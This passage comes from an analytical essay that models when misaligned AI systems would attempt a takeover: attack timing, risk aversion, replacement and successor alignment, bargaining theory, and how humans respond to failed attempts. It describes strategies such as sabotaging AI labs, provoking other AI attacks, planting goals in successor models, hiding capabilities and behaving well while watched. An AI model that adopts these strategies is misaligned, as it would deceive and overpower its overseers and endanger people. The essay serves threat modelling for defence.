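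If p grows by half each year while the number of rivals doubles, the system's final chance falls from the first day, so it should attack immediately, even if its chance of success is one in a million. By this argument, the systems that improve most slowly have the most reason to attack early, and people would see many hopeless attempts.

A system in that position might also try to stop new rivals from appearing. It could sabotage AI companies, or provoke another system into an attack that kills a few hundred people and frightens governments into restricting AI. Suppose it does this after three years, halving its own strength but cutting the growth in rivals from 100% to 20% a year. Its final chance of taking over would then rise to about 2%, twice its chance if it attacked on the first day. If it needed six years to arrange the slowdown, the slowdown would come too late to help. An attack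 that looks like a warning about AI could therefore serve the interests of another misaligned system, although people might still be right to heed the warning.

Alliances between rivals could be fragile. Suppose two systems each have a 50% chance of winning if both wait, and 20% if both attack. If only one attacks, it has a 51% chance and its victim has 10%. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both end up with 20%. But the gain from betraying a peaceful partner is only one percentage point, so a small penalty would remove it. Each would then keep the peace if it trusted the other to do the same.

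The battle-royale argument depends heavily on assuming that every system wants everything. Systems that get most of what they want from a small part of the world could divide it instead of fighting. The number of real rivals may also grow slowly, because only a few companies can afford to train the strongest models, and copies of one model may share a goal. Still, the argument gives good reason to doubt that many ambitious systems with incompatible goals would all wait for years.

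### Whether a system can trust its successors

A system has less reason to hurry if it expects its successor to want the same things. If q is the chance that the successor shares its goals and can continue its plan, the system loses only a fraction 1 − q of what it would otherwise lose by being replaced. When replacement is the only danger, the waiting rule uses h × (1 − q) in place of h. With h at 0.7 and q at 80%, this gives 0.14, so the system waits until its chance of success is 86% instead of 30%.

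Systems that help build their successors could raise q themselves. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), based on an interview with Ord, gives the example of a future GPT-8 that schemes while it designs GPT-9. GPT-8 could pass its objectives on to GPT-9, so one misaligned model could compromise a whole line of increasingly powerful systems. GPT-8 could then treat its own retirement as a step in a longer plan.

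But as long as nobody knows how to align AI, a misaligned system can't easily align its successor either. It might design GPT-9 to share its goals and end up with a model whose goals are slightly different. It could preserve its goals by copying its own parameters exactly, but the copy would be no more capable. For a system whose goals depend on fine details, q could therefore be low even if the system did most of the research itself.

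People can also lower q by having older, better-tested models build the new ones, or by having several independently trained models check the work. A misaligned system would then have less influence over the models that follow. This would give it a reason to act sooner, but with a lower chance of success. In the S-curve example, lowering q from 80% to zero cuts the chance that the plan survives and succeeds from about 35% to 2%.

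### Wars between rising and declining powers

Political scientists have studied similar problems of timing between states. Rendall and colleagues note that writers since Thucydides have seen uneven growth, and the resulting changes in power, as a cause of war. In 1995, James Fearon explained why states might fight even though war destroys things that both sides value. Both sides would usually prefer some division of territory or wealth to fighting, but they may disagree about who would win, or be unable to trust each other to keep to the deal.

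Suppose that people and a group of misaligned systems are dividing everything of value between them, and that each side would lose a tenth of the total by fighting, whoever won. The AI side thinks it would win 60% of the time, so it wants at least 50%. People think the AI side would win only 30% of the time, so they offer at most 40%. If they agreed on the odds, they could find a deal that both preferred to fighting, but they don't agree, so they fight.

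Disagreement of this kind is likely with AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can count planes and missiles but not AI power, and that assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Secret cyberattacks make this worse, because one side could enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already compromised its systems. They are writing about rival states, but people would have the same trouble judging a misaligned system that was hiding its strength.

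Changes in power can lead to conflict even if both sides know the odds. Suppose the AI side would have a 10% chance of winning a war now and a 60% chance next year, and each side would lose 10% of the total at stake by fighting. If people fight now, they can expect 80% of the total (90% minus the 10% loss). If they wait, they will get at most half, because the AI side could expect 50% from fighting next year and will accept no less. People therefore do better by fighting now. The AI side would gain nothing from a war this year and would be willing to promise to settle for 10% forever, but people have no way to hold it to that promise once it is stronger.

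In this theory, the side whose power is declining has the reason to strike. AI in general is gaining power relative to people, so people have the stronger reason to act early, for example by switching systems off while that is still easy. But a single model that will soon be replaced is losing power even while AI in general gains it, so it may also have a reason to strike. If it expects people to act first, h goes up and it has even less reason to wait.

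In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to AI with roughly human abilities. He argues that bargaining would be especially likely to fail, because people can't measure AI capabilities well and because sudden improvements could shift the balance of power. His proposed remedies include better measurement of capabilities and limits on how much they improve.

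The comparison with states has limits, because a developer can retrain a model it controls and read its files every night, and a state can't do either to its neighbour. For now, people may be able to deal with most misaligned models without anything like a war. The theory becomes more relevant as systems get harder to switch off and people depend on them more.

### The factors together

The attempt point also depends on the balance between attack and defence and on the share of AI power that misaligned systems hold. The general contest formula combines these with the break-even probability. With k = 2, it is

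p/(1 − p) = λ × (s/(1 − s))²,

where s is the misaligned share and λ is the attacker's advantage when both sides are equally strong. A system that doesn't expect to gain by waiting acts when p reaches p*, which is 1% for the risk-neutral system and 63% for the risk-averse one. The takeover threshold is where p reaches 50%.

Suppose s starts at 1% and its odds, s/(1 − s), double every year. The table gives the misaligned share at each point and the time it takes to get there.

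| Attacker's advantage λ | Takeover threshold | Risk-neutral system acts | Risk-averse system acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% (5.0 years) | 3% (1.7 years) | 29% (5.4 years) |
| 1 | 50% (6.6 years) | 9% (3.3 years) | 57% (7.0 years) |
| 0.1 | 76% (8.3 years) | 24% (5.0 years) | 81% (8.7 years) |

The risk-neutral system acts 3.3 years before the takeover threshold in every row, with only a 1% chance of success. The risk-averse system acts about five months after the threshold, when it will probably win. Early attempts by risk-neutral systems therefore mostly fail, which gives people a warning. Risk aversion delays or prevents an attempt, but makes any attempt that does happen much more likely to succeed.

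Making the system risk-averse delays its attempt by 3.7 years. Strengthening defence by cutting λ by a factor of 100 has a similar effect, delaying every date by 3.3 years. Such a large improvement in defence gains so little time because the misaligned share grows exponentially in this example and soon offsets any one-time improvement.

Defence and risk aversion help much more if the misaligned share stops growing. Suppose it levels off at 25%, about where it ends up in EleutherAI's central run. The risk-averse system never acts in any of the three rows, because it needs a share of at least 29%. The risk-neutral system acts in all three, although with λ at 0.1 it needs 24% and might take much longer than five years to get there, because growth slows as the share approaches 25%.

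When λ is 10, people can be past the takeover threshold without a takeover. At a share of 25%, an attempt would have a 53% chance of success, and the system holds back only because it is cautious. If it came to believe it had only an 80% chance of getting its promised reward, its p* would fall from 63% to 51%, and it would attack. It would also attack if λ rose to about 15.5. A levelled-off share is much safer when λ is 1, because the same system would have a 10% chance of success and would attack only if a broken promise damaged its trust far more.

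The gap between the two kinds of system also depends on k, which sets how much relative strength affects the outcome. With λ at 1 and k at 1, the risk-neutral system acts immediately and the risk-averse one after 7.4 years. With k at 3, the risk-neutral system acts after 4.4 years and the risk-averse one after 6.9. When strength matters more, a weak attacker has almost no chance of winning, so even a risk-neutral system has to wait.

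### How patience changes the result

These dates assume that each system acts as soon as an attempt beats cooperation. But the odds of success quadruple every year in the example, so a system that can wait gains a lot by waiting. The next table uses the waiting rule with cooperation included and λ set to 1.

| Risk of replacement or discovery | Risk-neutral system acts | Risk-averse system acts |
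|---|---|---|
| So high that waiting never pays | at 1%, after 3.3 years | at 63%, after 7.0 years |
| h = 1.4 a year | at 10%, after 5.0 years | at 79%, after 7.6 years |
| h = 0.1 a year | at 93%, after 8.5 years | at 97%, after 9.3 years |

With h at 1.4, the initial system will almost certainly have been replaced within five years, so the table describes whichever system is running by then.

When h is low, the risk-neutral system gives no early warning, because it waits until almost two years after the takeover threshold, when its chance of success is 93%. Early failures therefore require systems that accept poor odds and either have a reason to hurry or misunderstand their situation. Ambitious systems are most likely to reveal themselves by failing if people replace models often, watch them closely and keep them from shaping their successors.

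This also affects how people should interpret a period without takeover attempts. Suppose AI systems are equally likely to be aligned, misaligned and hasty, or misaligned and patient. After several years without an attempt, people can rule out hasty systems. The chance that the systems are misaligned falls from 67% to 50%, but the chance that they are misaligned and patient rises from 33% to 50%. People would then have reason to worry less about an attempt in the near future but more about a later, stronger one.

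### Whether people would respond to a failure

A failed attempt helps only if people respond to it. In the example with λ at 1, the hasty risk-neutral system fails after 3.3 years, which leaves another 3.3 years before misaligned systems reach the takeover threshold. If people then cut λ to 0.1, misaligned systems would reach the threshold only 1.7 years later than they otherwise would. If people made the odds of the misaligned share double every two years instead of every year, the delay would be 3.3 years. If they stopped the share from growing, it would stay at 9%, below the threshold.

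The incidents of 2026 give some evidence about how people respond. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its training and tightened its security, and other companies later slowed down too. The companies made these sacrifices even though nobody had been killed. But the agents were trying to pass a test, so the incident is weak evidence of how people would react to an AI that tried to seize power and failed.

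The political response is harder to judge. When Sam Altman visited Washington after the attack to present a new model, reporters asked him whether Hugging Face had come up in his meetings, and he answered "not really", according to notes quoted by Zvi in *AI #179 Part 2*. Altman also said OpenAI had permanently deactivated the rogue model and he was open to mandatory testing of models before release, but that the "right version matters a lot". His "not really" is weak evidence that lawmakers didn't care, because he runs the company responsible and had come to talk about something else.

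Competition may also weaken the effect of a warning. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that believes this may see an accident at an American company as a reason to fix the problem quickly and continue development, especially if it expects China to continue too. The same accident could instead help two rivals agree on limits, if each concludes that it can't control its own systems.

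Ord is unsure whether warnings would change many minds. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he recalls the attention Microsoft's Bing chatbot got when it tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife, but he thinks people may stop paying attention after enough such stories. Researchers have already published many tests in which models deceive someone, and a long series of minor incidents outside the lab might become just as familiar. Wiblin is somewhat more hopeful. He thinks that the return to reinforcement learning, which can teach models to cheat, has made early failures more likely, and that people should plan for the moments when the public suddenly notices.

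The speed of progress also affects how much warning we get. People used weaker versions of cars and guns first, which gave them time to learn how the technology could go wrong. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists the loss of such warnings among the dangers of AI that improves itself. If systems go from harmless to overwhelming in a few months, a failed takeover attempt may come too late for a parliament to pass a law in response, or may never come.

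People could look for warning signs before a system attempts a takeover. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggests spending heavily to run very capable systems years before they are cheap enough for general use, so that researchers can study what motivates them. Ord imagines spending $6 million on a six-hour demonstration of superhuman intelligence at the United Nations. A demonstration might persuade governments that such systems are coming, but it wouldn't reveal a patient misaligned system, which would have good reason to behave well while governments were watching.

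### What the joint example leaves out

The joint example treats an attempt as a single event, but hasty systems might keep trying. Early failures would then be reassuring only if defences improved after them. If each independent attempt had a 1% chance of success, there would be a 50% chance of at least one success after 69 attempts. If people learned enough from every failure to cut the next attempt's chance by a tenth, the total chance would stay below 10% however many attempts followed.

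Defences would also change even if there were no warning. Companies and governments keep improving their security, while their growing dependence on AI creates new weaknesses. If λ starts at 1 and halves every year while the misaligned share grows as before, misaligned systems reach the takeover threshold after 13.3 years, compared with 6.6 if λ stays constant. If λ falls by a factor of four each year, their chance of success never rises. If λ doubles every year, they reach the threshold after 4.4 years.

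OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the strongest reason he sees to keep training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). He wants aligned systems to protect infrastructure and stop rogue agents in real time, but he warns against using this as an excuse for recklessness. In the formula, such systems would lower λ if they were aligned. If developers mistakenly believed they were aligned, deploying them would raise s and put misaligned systems in charge of the defences.

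The example also treats all misaligned systems as one side. If half of their power stays neutral, the attackers need the ratio of misaligned power to all other power to be twice as high, which delays every date in the joint table by exactly one year. If only a quarter takes part, the delay is two years. Systems that expect this kind of disagreement may wait until they are sure of their allies, or act alone despite poor odds because they expect no help.

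Finally, the systems may misjudge their odds. A risk-averse system that overestimates its odds tenfold will act when it believes its chance of success is 63%, though the true chance is 15%. One that underestimates them tenfold will wait until its true chance is 94%. If many systems make independent mistakes, the most overconfident ones will tend to act first, so the earliest attempts would fail more often than the systems expect. People could increase such mistakes by hiding some of their defences, but a system isn't deterred by a defence it doesn't know about.
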